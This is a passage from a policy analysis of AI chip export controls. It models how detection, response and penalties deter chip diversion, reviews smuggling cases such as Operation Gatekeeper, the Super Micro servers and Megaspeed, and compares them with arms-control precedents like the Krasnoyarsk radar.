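
The table keeps *G* at $0.9 billion and sets *S* at $2 billion. All the figures are assumptions.

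| Chance of detection (*p*) | Chance of response (*r*) | Expected penalty | Violator's expected net gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | $0.54 billion | $0.36 billion | No |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | $0.60 billion | $0.30 billion | No |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | $1.08 billion | −$0.18 billion | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | $0.84 billion | $0.06 billion | No |

When the chance of a response, *r*, is 0.3, even perfect detection won't deter the violator. Raising the chance of detection, *p*, from 0.9 to 1 adds only $60 million to the expected penalty, while raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.4 adds $180 million. If the chips already report reliably, spending money on better timing servers would do less for deterrence than making a response more credible. Detection still matters once a response is likely, because with *r* at 0.6, deterrence fails if *p* drops below 0.75.

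A violator can also choose the method that is hardest to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose outsiders have a 90% chance of detecting that chips were moved to Shenzhen, but only a 20% chance of detecting that a prohibited user took them over in Kuala Lumpur. If both would serve the violator equally well, it will choose the takeover. Even if detection were certain to bring a response, the expected penalty would be only $0.4 billion.

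The technical literature often leaves out *r* and *S*. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, separate the technical mechanisms that check compliance from an agreement's rules and the institutions that penalise violations, and study only the mechanisms. Their last resort for a monitored facility is a complete shutdown, which an uncooperative host would prevent.

### False accusations and refused inspections

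The inequality assumes that a country which complies is safe from punishment. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, drop that assumption. In their model, the inspected country compares the expected value of evading with that of complying, and it takes into account that outsiders may respond to a violation that never happened. If the chance of a wrongful penalty is *f*, the condition for compliance in the present notation becomes:

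*(p × r − f) × S > G*

In the case where deterrence worked, *p* was 0.9 and *r* was 0.6. If *f* is 0.1, complying now has an expected cost of $0.2 billion. Violating adds only $0.88 billion to the expected penalty, slightly less than the $0.9 billion it brings in, so deterrence fails. Punishing every operator whose chips miss a report would catch more smugglers, but it would also punish operators with a broken switch and weaken their incentive to comply.

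Lippitz and Strait note that inspections can reduce this problem by clearing the innocent. Inspections can also backfire if governments wait for inspectors to confirm a suspicion before responding, because the host can then prevent the response by refusing entry or moving the evidence before inspectors arrive. For an uncooperative host, *r* may then be close to zero however good the chip evidence is.

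Verification also makes violations more expensive to hide, so it can deter a little even when no penalty follows. A smuggler may have to pay for private cable or divide the chips among four warehouses, and each expense reduces *G*. But this deterrent depends on the violator wanting to hide. A government that has openly seized a data centre can leave the chips in one building and avoid these expenses.

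Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimates of *p*, *r* and *S*. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) discusses a Soviet radar that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The likelihood of detection did not deter Moscow, because it expected a response it could accept. Similarly, a secret timing server in Hong Kong can't deter a violator who doesn't know about it.

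### When the gain comes before the penalty

So far the model assumes that gains and penalties arrive at the same time. Suppose instead that the chips produce their $0.9 billion evenly over three years, or $25 million a month. A shutdown after six months would leave the violator with $150 million. A penalty after six months would let the violator keep the chips and earn the other $750 million, so the penalty has to be large enough to offset that too.

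Deterrence is weaker if most of the gain comes early, for instance because the violator needs the chips only for one large training run. Suppose the violator gets the full $0.9 billion almost immediately, the penalty arrives two years later, and the violator discounts future costs by 10% a year. The $2 billion penalty is then worth about $1.65 billion today. Even with *p* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.6, the expected penalty is about $0.89 billion, slightly too little to deter.

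*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which two countries agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Each needs time to respond if it discovers the other cheating. But computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and only 5.74 months two years into it. With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, and they depend on assumed national payoffs.

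In Gan's model, the injured country responds by restarting its own development, which it can do without the violator's permission. This reduces *G* instead of imposing *S*, because a technological lead is worth less if a rival quickly closes it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement is likely to be more stable if it makes a large lead difficult for a defector to build. This response matters most to a government that wants to win a race. A company in Shenzhen that rents out smuggled chips would lose much less if American developers sped up.

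Timing also affects whether an exposed violator has a reason to stop. If its gains accrue evenly, after 18 months it still has $450 million to gain by continuing. By this arithmetic, a $500 million penalty would be enough to persuade it to stop, provided other countries would cancel the penalty in return. If they would impose the penalty regardless, even $2 billion would not persuade it, because stopping would save it nothing. Roberts describes a similar difficulty with Iraq, where American leaders hinted that sanctions would remain until Saddam Hussein left power, even if inspectors found no banned weapons.

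The same reasoning applies before a violation. The November licensing rule may be a sensible precaution, but by itself it gives the five countries' governments no reason to behave better. The prospect of easier licences for countries that comply might give them one.

### Buyers who need more chips

A violator who expects to buy chips legally again has more to lose. Suppose the Kuala Lumpur operator makes $400 million a year from chips it buys legally. A five-year ban on sales would cost it $2 billion, the figure for *S* in the table. If the operator expects governments to lift the ban after two years, *S* falls to $0.8 billion. That is less than *G*, so the ban would not deter the operator even if detection and response were both certain.

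The threat of losing trade can deter a violator only if that trade is lawful. A buyer in Shenzhen that can't get a licence would lose no lawful purchases if Nvidia refused to deal with it. Closing the buyer's smuggling route is worth doing because it would reduce the number of chips the buyer could get later. But the buyer would also give up those chips by complying, so the threat of losing them can't persuade it to comply.

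If the first diversion leads to a strong public statement but no penalty, the violator will probably lower its estimate of *r* before the next one. Publishing evidence without acting on it could then make later violations more likely, though a government that intends to act eventually may still have good reasons to publish early.

### Survival, prestige and the next 10,000 chips

A government may not measure its gain in money. Koch and colleagues examined four arms-control disputes and concluded that differences in stakes and resolve may matter more than anything else. In three of the four, the violator generally cared much more about violating than the enforcers did about stopping it. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il believed that the survival of their regimes was at stake. Every case involved a violation, so the study can't show how often deterrence succeeds, but it does show why a $2 billion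 penalty may be irrelevant to some governments. Verification also can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists, according to an analysis of AI agreements in War on the Rocks.

Exposure may even benefit such a government. Roberts observes that confrontation brought Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il legitimacy at home and some political support abroad. A leader who has publicly denounced foreign interference may also find it harder to return the chips quietly.

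However, a country can regard AI as essential to its survival without valuing every chip enormously. Lippitz and Strait assume that each additional weapon is worth less to a country than the one before, because the country fills the most important roles first. The same is probably true of chips. If China has already obtained several hundred thousand smuggled processors, the next 10,000 are unlikely to decide its future, and a moderate penalty could still affect whether anyone bothers to get them.

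Penalties may therefore limit the size of a violation they can't prevent, but only if *S* increases with the number of chips diverted. If diverting 1,000 chips brings the same punishment as diverting 10,000, a violator who has decided to accept the punishment might as well divert 10,000.

### Responders who also lose money

A larger penalty can deter less if it also hurts the countries that would impose it. Suppose limited sanctions would cost the violator $2 billion and outsiders have a 60% chance of imposing them. With *p* at 0.9, the expected penalty is $1.08 billion. Broader sanctions would cost the violator $4 billion, but they would hurt the outsiders' own exporters so badly that the chance of imposing them is only 20%. The expected penalty is then $0.72 billion, and the violator proceeds.

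In version B, for example, if sales to Malaysia ended, Nvidia would lose customers who had done nothing wrong, and other governments might worry about their own companies' data centres there. They would all have a reason to ask for more evidence. Roberts similarly suspected that America's allies sometimes found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment.

Agreement also doesn't always last. Some permanent members of the UN Security Council became eager to resume oil trade with Iraq and began to put that ahead of eliminating its weapons. A violator that expects the same to happen over chips will take the threatened penalty less seriously from the start. It can also help weaken the agreement by offering contracts to the least committed countries.

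### Who has to be deterred?

The model has only one violator, but a diversion usually needs several people and organisations, and each has its own gains and fears.

The host state may want computing capacity for military or industrial reasons, and it can spread the cost of a penalty over a whole economy. But Roberts stresses that competing groups within a government influence what it does. A trade ministry might worry about losing foreign investment while a security service wants the chips. Exposure could strengthen the ministry's case, especially if the security service had kept the operation secret from the ministry.

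A commercial operator is usually easier to deter, because its business partners might leave. But this pressure works only while the operator has a choice. If soldiers have taken over the data centre, the company can't comply, and threatening to penalise it won't influence the people now running the chips.

Intermediaries such as shipping agents and brokers receive only a small part of *G*. Suppose an agent earns $10 million for moving the crates and would lose $100 million in fines and business if punished. Outsiders have a 90% chance of discovering that the chips are missing but then only a 50% chance of tracing the shipment to the agent, so *p* for the agent is 0.45. Even with *r* at 0.3, the expected penalty is $13.5 million, and the agent should refuse the job.

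The agent might accept for $14 million, though, and a buyer expecting to gain $0.9 billion can easily pay the extra. Prison is harder to compensate for than a fine, at least for agents who live in or travel to countries that would arrest them. If a shell company owns only $5 million in assets and nobody can identify its owners, a fine of $100 million deters it no more than a fine of $5 million.

Individual officials may fear exposure more than their government does. NSI's *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on how deterrence affects individuals, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment influences behaviour more than any other factor. It also reports that deterrence tends to be a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance. A customs officer who takes a bribe to ignore smuggled chips would normally worry about prosecution at home. If the host government won't prosecute,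 only foreign measures remain, such as a travel ban or a frozen bank account. These may matter to an officer with savings in London, but much less to one who has never left the country. An officer acting on orders may also have more to fear from refusing them than from foreign sanctions.

Outsiders can threaten more of these people in version A, because somebody has to pack the chips, falsify the paperwork and get the crates through customs. The takeover in version B needs no shipper or customs officer. If the new user already controls the building, a few administrators can change the passwords, and the host government may be able to protect all of those administrators.

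## What can other countries do with the evidence?

A signed reply identifies a chip, but penalties apply to people and companies. To link the chip to those responsible, investigators need sales files, bank records and witnesses, many of them in countries where the investigators have no authority.

### From a chip to the people responsible

Suppose that in version A, one of the 10,000 missing chips signs a fast reply to the server in Hong Kong. Investigators then know which chip replied and that it is in or near southern China. The table lists what they would look for next.

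| Step | What investigators want to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Which device replied, and roughly where it is | The signature and the timing |
| Sale | Which server maker and which customer bought it | Sales records of Nvidia and the server maker |
| Licence | Which site and users Commerce approved | Commerce Department files |
| Reseller and shipper | Who sold it on or moved it | Invoices, customs forms, bank transfers, witnesses |
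| Operator | Who runs it now | Leases, electricity bills, network records, informants |
| State sponsor | Whether a government ordered or paid for the move | Intercepted messages, payment trails, defectors |

The chip's own evidence fills only the first row. Nvidia and Commerce could probably fill in the next two rows quickly, since they have the files and a reason to help. The files would show that Commerce licensed this chip for Kuala Lumpur, but not who moved it.

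Even limited evidence would improve on the situation described in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The paper found that exporters and US Commerce Department officials had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export.

Records are less reliable at the reseller, because smugglers falsify them there. In a March 2026 case, the US Department of Justice alleges that three defendants named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China. Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that, typically, a shell company in a third country imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. An investigator who arrives six months later may therefore find nobody to question.

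Identifying a state sponsor is even harder. Money from China may not come from the Chinese government, and a company with military customers may have smuggled chips for commercial reasons. Proof would normally have to come from intelligence agencies, which may not want to publish it.

The uncertainties multiply. Suppose investigators have an 80% chance of getting from the sale to the reseller, the same chance of getting from the reseller to the shipper, and so on to the new operator and then a sponsor. They would complete all four steps only about 41% of the time, even if the chip's identity were certain. (A witness who knows the whole scheme can let them skip some of these steps.)

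In version B, investigators know about the chips, the sale, the licence and the building from the start, but not which customer logs in. To find out, they need the operator's accounts or evidence of who pays the bills. Financing can provide a lead. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. The loan shows who might have had influence over the data centre, but not who used the processors.

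### Penalties from abroad

Nvidia can act sooner than a government because it can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone. It can also withhold repairs and software help. The company said in March 2026 that it does not service or support diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Attestation could make it easier to withhold support, since Nvidia could check a chip's identity before releasing an update. The owner could still hire an independent technician or copy the update from a lawful customer, and the chips would keep running in the meantime.

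The US Commerce Department can put a company on its *Entity List*, a blacklist. Suppliers then need a licence to send the company anything covered by US export controls. Commerce will review applications to supply Megaspeed under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing affects the named company and any supplier worried about breaking US law. Its main weakness, according to CNAS, is that a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose the old one. Chip identities would help because the keys in the chips stay the same when the company name changes. If chips sold to a blacklisted firm start replying from a new company's data centre, Commerce has a reason to investigate that company.

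Financial sanctions go further than an entry on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, because they let the US Treasury freeze a target's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks often drop the target too, because they need access to dollars. Sanctions could therefore hurt a broker who no longer needs American chips but still needs a bank. The owner of an anonymous shell company can escape sanctions, at least until someone identifies the owner.

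Prosecutors can punish individuals, but only those a cooperating government can arrest. The Huawei case shows some of the limits of prosecution. American prosecutors announced charges against the Chinese telecoms company in early 2019, and a Brooklyn jury convicted it on 10 of 12 counts in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The counts concerned trade secrets, dealings with sanctioned countries and false statements to banks and officials. No individual was on trial, and the United States had already dropped its case against the executive Meng Wanzhou under a deal that let her return to China in 2021. Huawei could owe billions of dollars when the court sentences it next September, but it plans to appeal, and it kept growing worldwide in the nearly eight years between the charges and the verdict.

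Other governments can prosecute people whom Washington can't reach, but only under their own laws. Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally, as HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* notes, but it does prosecute fraud. Its authorities have brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two companies that bought 917 servers between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The authorities allege that the companies had reason to link the servers to criminal activity by the seller. A signed reply from Shenzhen would be useful to a prosecutor in Singapore mainly as evidence that somebody had lied about where the servers were going.

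A diplomatic complaint is the easiest option and the only one addressed to the host government. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a US–China channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). American officials might use it to identify the missing chips and ask privately for an explanation, which would let Beijing act against a smuggler without appearing to give in. But the channel may not cover smuggling, and China has little reason to help enforce controls it considers illegitimate. When Commerce blacklisted 80 entities in March 2025, many of them Chinese, Beijing accused Washington of "weaponizing" trade and promised "necessary measures" to defend its companies, according to Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China*.

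### Operation Gatekeeper

As far as the public record shows, none of the three best-known American investigations into AI chip smuggling began with a signed report from a chip. All the evidence that officials have described came from conventional detective work.

Operation Gatekeeper concerned Nvidia H100 and H200 processors that smugglers bought inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips. They falsified the shipping papers. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

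The announcement doesn't explain how investigators first noticed Hsu. Agents arrested him in May 2025, about seven months after the earliest shipments, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors declined to speculate about whether a foreign government was involved. They also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, whom agents arrested in Virginia and New York that autumn. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN. The claims against Yuan and Gong were still allegations when the Justice Department announced the case in December.

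The US government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, though the announcement doesn't give separate figures for the two. The US Attorney in Houston said his office had kept about $100 million more from going overseas. Other chips did reach China, Hong Kong and elsewhere. The government could seize some of the chips without a foreign government's cooperation because they were still within reach of American officers.

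On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, as The Wire China (2026) noted. The H200, one of the two chip models that Hsu had smuggled, was about to become available to approved Chinese buyers. A government will find it harder to ask allies to punish smuggling if it is also relaxing the rule that the smugglers broke.

### The Super Micro servers

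The March 2026 charges involve far more money. Prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Super Micro is not a defendant.

That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Press reports often mistake this for the value of the servers diverted. Prosecutors give a figure for only one diversion, of at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of April and May 2025. More servers probably went to China, but the charges don't include a total.

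Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases to make the buyer appear to have enough space for its servers. The conspirators allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers for an audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

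The scheme began around October 2023, according to the account of the indictment in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges came some 29 months later, ten months after the $510 million shipments. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Of the other two defendants, Chang is still a fugitive and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial to March 2027. Investigators traced the servers to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, but Alibaba denies receiving them.

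The authorities have recovered little. Super Micro says its work with Taiwanese authorities led them to seize 50 servers that someone had bought by deception after they were sold to an authorised reseller, according to *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews. It is unclear whether these servers were part of the shipments in the American case. Even if they were, and each cost $500,000, their total value would be $25 million, about 5% of the value of what allegedly went to China in those few weeks.

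Attestation would probably have helped more here than in Operation Gatekeeper. The buyer kept ordering from Super Micro for two years, so the company could have required signed replies from the last batch, timed from a nearby server, before it shipped the next one. The dummies would have failed this check immediately. But the people who allegedly overrode the compliance holds might also have ignored missing replies, which is a good reason to send the replies to Commerce as well as to the seller.

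### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is under suspicion, but no prosecutor has charged it and it denies breaking any rules. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after what it calls "proactive monitoring" of possible diversion. The department hasn't said what it monitored. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, in June.

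Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that same month, but Commerce didn't put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, along with Apex, Speedmatrix and four other firms. That was ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the delay. Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain why the listing took so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Before that, Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June that Commerce had held off adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. In these cases, unwillingness to act seems to have held up enforcement as much as a lack of evidence did.

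The listing may also be weaker than it looks. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says Commerce left out the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Megaspeed could therefore still buy foreign-made chips that no other US rule covers. McGuire concludes that the listing has "ZERO effect", but that may be an overstatement, because a separate rule from the week before requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

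Investigators abroad have also not established that any chips were diverted. Malaysia's trade ministry is still examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any hardware, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that any left the country. Singapore investigated Alice Huang and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. No seizure has followed, and nobody has shown publicly that any chips are missing.

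Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases range from $2 billion to $4.6 billion, mostly because they measure different things. The lower figure, from a New York Times investigation, is the value of the processors that Megaspeed committed in 2024 to buy over the next year (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). The higher figure is the value of the Nvidia hardware it imported from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and ownership records. Filings show that Megaspeed's assets grew from only $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, so most of the imports probably came in 2024 and 2025, and the two figures are compatible. Neither is an estimate of how much went to China, and chips that Chinese customers used remotely may never have left Southeast Asia.

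Megaspeed said in November that it had hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. Signed and timed replies from every chip would make that inventory much more convincing. If the chips are in the data centres where Megaspeed says they are, the replies could largely clear it of smuggling hardware. They would not show whether it rented computing power to prohibited customers.

### The November 2026 rule

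Commerce tightened the rules for the region before any finding against Megaspeed. In March, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren had urged it to pause licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. The rule of 16 November requires licences for chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries, and it restricts remote access to chips anywhere in the world.

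The remote-access part applies to any company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them.

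The rule can also reach chips that are already installed. In version B, if the prohibited user is a Chinese company and the chips are H100-class, the takeover is about 27 times the limit, and the operator would have broken American law even though no chip had moved. Commerce would still need to know who the customer was, and it can't learn that from the chips, so the rule puts the burden on the operator. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must presume a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A host government can forbid the operator to answer, but the operator may then get no more chips.

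The five countries' governments have something to gain from cooperating. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, Commerce will weigh each country's own export controls and its coordination with American enforcement when it reviews licences, and may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

Lawful users bear much of the burden. A Malaysian university with no Chinese partners now has to wait for a licence because smugglers have used companies in Malaysia. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Data centres outside the five countries have to check who owns their customers, and those already serving restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, and will immediately disrupt the business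 of some chip designers in countries such as Israel, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nvidia warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact" on its business, The Standard reports.

Evidence from chips might reduce some of these costs. CNAS argues that controls are so broad partly because officials can't see where chips go after export, and that this encourages foreign companies to avoid American suppliers. Commerce could offer faster licences to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur whose chips reliably respond from nearby. The November exemption instead depends on where the recipient has its headquarters, which is a poor guide to whether an individual shipment is safe.

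The November list also leaves out some transit countries. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Of those three countries, only Malaysia is on the list. Commerce can add others, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, but smugglers can probably change routes faster than officials can write a new rule.

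A court might also have to decide whether Commerce has the power to regulate remote access. Commerce had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it had supported a bill that would have given it that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator facing a penalty could cite both in its defence.

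### Uses that need no penalty

Governments can use evidence from chips even if they don't intend to punish anyone. The US Commerce Department has few investigators for the number of chips it licenses, so it has to choose which cases to investigate first. If chips have stopped reporting at 40 data centres, it might start with the one where 10,000 stopped in a week and leave those with a handful of faults for later. Customs officers in other countries could also use a list of the missing chips' serial numbers to find and seize a crate before it reached an uncooperative country.

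The pattern across many chips may be more useful than any single trace. If missing processors from six unrelated buyers all passed through the same freight company, investigators have found a probable smuggling route, even if they haven't solved any of the individual cases. CNAS similarly argues that location checks could show which countries and companies resell chips into China, allowing narrower controls.

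Intelligence analysts can also use the evidence to estimate how much computing power a rival has. Suppose they think a Chinese developer has 40,000 advanced chips, then learn that it has also received the 10,000 from Kuala Lumpur. If the developer can use all 50,000 together, a training run would take about 80 days instead of 100. A government might then expect the developer's next model sooner, or prepare earlier for what that model could do.

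When analysts discover smuggled chips, they have to avoid counting them twice. An estimate of 40,000 chips may already include an allowance for smuggling, in which case the discovery confirms part of the estimate rather than raising it. Analysts also need to find out where the chips went, because 10,000 chips divided among dozens of small buyers wouldn't speed up anyone's largest training run by much.

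Public records alone give a very incomplete count of restricted chips. In Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. If chips had been sending reports before they disappeared, analysts could start from the number missing rather than the few that appear in tenders.

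Counting only the chips inside China would underestimate what Chinese developers can use, because they can also use chips abroad. According to a New York Times report summarised by Hindustan Times, a Malaysian data centre known as A201 is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and is expected to supply a Chinese technology company. Location reports would correctly place those servers in Malaysia, so an analyst who sorted chips by country would leave them out of the Chinese total.

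## Has exposure changed states' behaviour in other fields?

Governments have often exposed violations that they could not, or would not, stop by force. The four cases below are well known rather than typical, so they can't show how often exposure works, but they show what else was happening when an accused state changed its behaviour.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | North Korea's plutonium | Chinese military hackers |
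|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Satellite photographs | Intelligence on flight tests | Inspectors' samples | Traces left in company networks |
| Who saw it | US officials, later visitors to the site | US officials, later NATO allies | International inspectors | US investigators, then readers of the indictment |
| Denial | "It tracks objects in space" | No such missile, then "its range is legal" | The declaration was complete | The charges were invented |
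| Response | No new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone | Talks, economic measures, withdrawal from the treaty | Threat of sanctions, offer of reactors and fuel | Criminal charges, threat of sanctions |
| Delay | 75 months from detection to admission | 53 months from US finding to NATO agreement | About two years from discrepancy to deal | 16 months from indictment to pledge |
| Outcome | The Soviet Union took the radar down | Russia kept the missile and the treaty ended | A freeze that lasted about eight years | Fewer detected thefts for a time |

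### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each country could build new early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might also guide interceptors. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It had been under construction for several years, and cloud and the long Arctic night had helped to delay its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that the radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

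Moscow couldn't deny where the radar stood or which way it faced, so it said that the radar would track objects in space. Michael Krepon, an arms-control specialist, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that this was "not entirely false". But he cites two former Soviet experts who said that the defence ministry had chosen the inland site mainly to save money, since building in the far north would have been extremely difficult. In a note of 24 December 1986, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Communist Party staff acknowledged that the radar's position contradicted the treaty.

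American officials were not entirely candid either. They warned in public that the radar could direct a nationwide missile defence. A CIA report of June 1986 correctly concluded that it was meant to close a gap in early warning (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*), but the government did not declassify the report until 2000. The treaty also forbade an early-warning radar at that site, so officials were still right that the radar violated it.

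For years, public accusations achieved very little. In 1985, as new talks were about to open in Geneva, the Los Angeles Times reported that the Reagan administration had charged Moscow with 14 violations of arms agreements but had done nothing about them. The head of the US arms-control agency said that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security.

The Soviet position began to shift in 1987. That September, Moscow let members of Congress and journalists tour the site, where they took over 1,000 photographs. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered a one-year pause in construction. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. A month later, in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, six senior Soviet officials still proposed a trade in which Moscow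 would mothball the radar if Washington did the same with its radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries stayed in the ABM Treaty for ten years.

Moscow made a similar offer publicly in July 1988, while still denying any violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Washington then declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the paper's *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Washington was more flexible in private. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a September memo from Nitze and Timbie to Shultz, listed the two antennas and their buildings as the parts that had to go. It suggested that the power supply might stay and that the two governments could issue a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty.

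Gorbachev dropped his conditions a year later, in September 1989, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October. American officials saw signs of dismantling only in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

Exposure was necessary for this outcome, because Washington couldn't have demanded the removal of a radar it didn't know about. But the Soviet leaders already knew the facts, so they can't have changed their minds because they learned something new. They wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and the radar was an obstacle to it. Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that removing the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to the new agreement. Moscow stood to benefit from complying because Washington would then drop its objection.

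Other things made the concession easier. The radar was unfinished and had never operated, so the Soviet Union gave up little by demolishing it. Its leaders could also blame the military and their predecessors. Shevardnadze said that they had needed time to learn "the whole truth". Hoffman calls this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* suggests that the Soviet Union also made the admission to remove an American argument for building missile defences.

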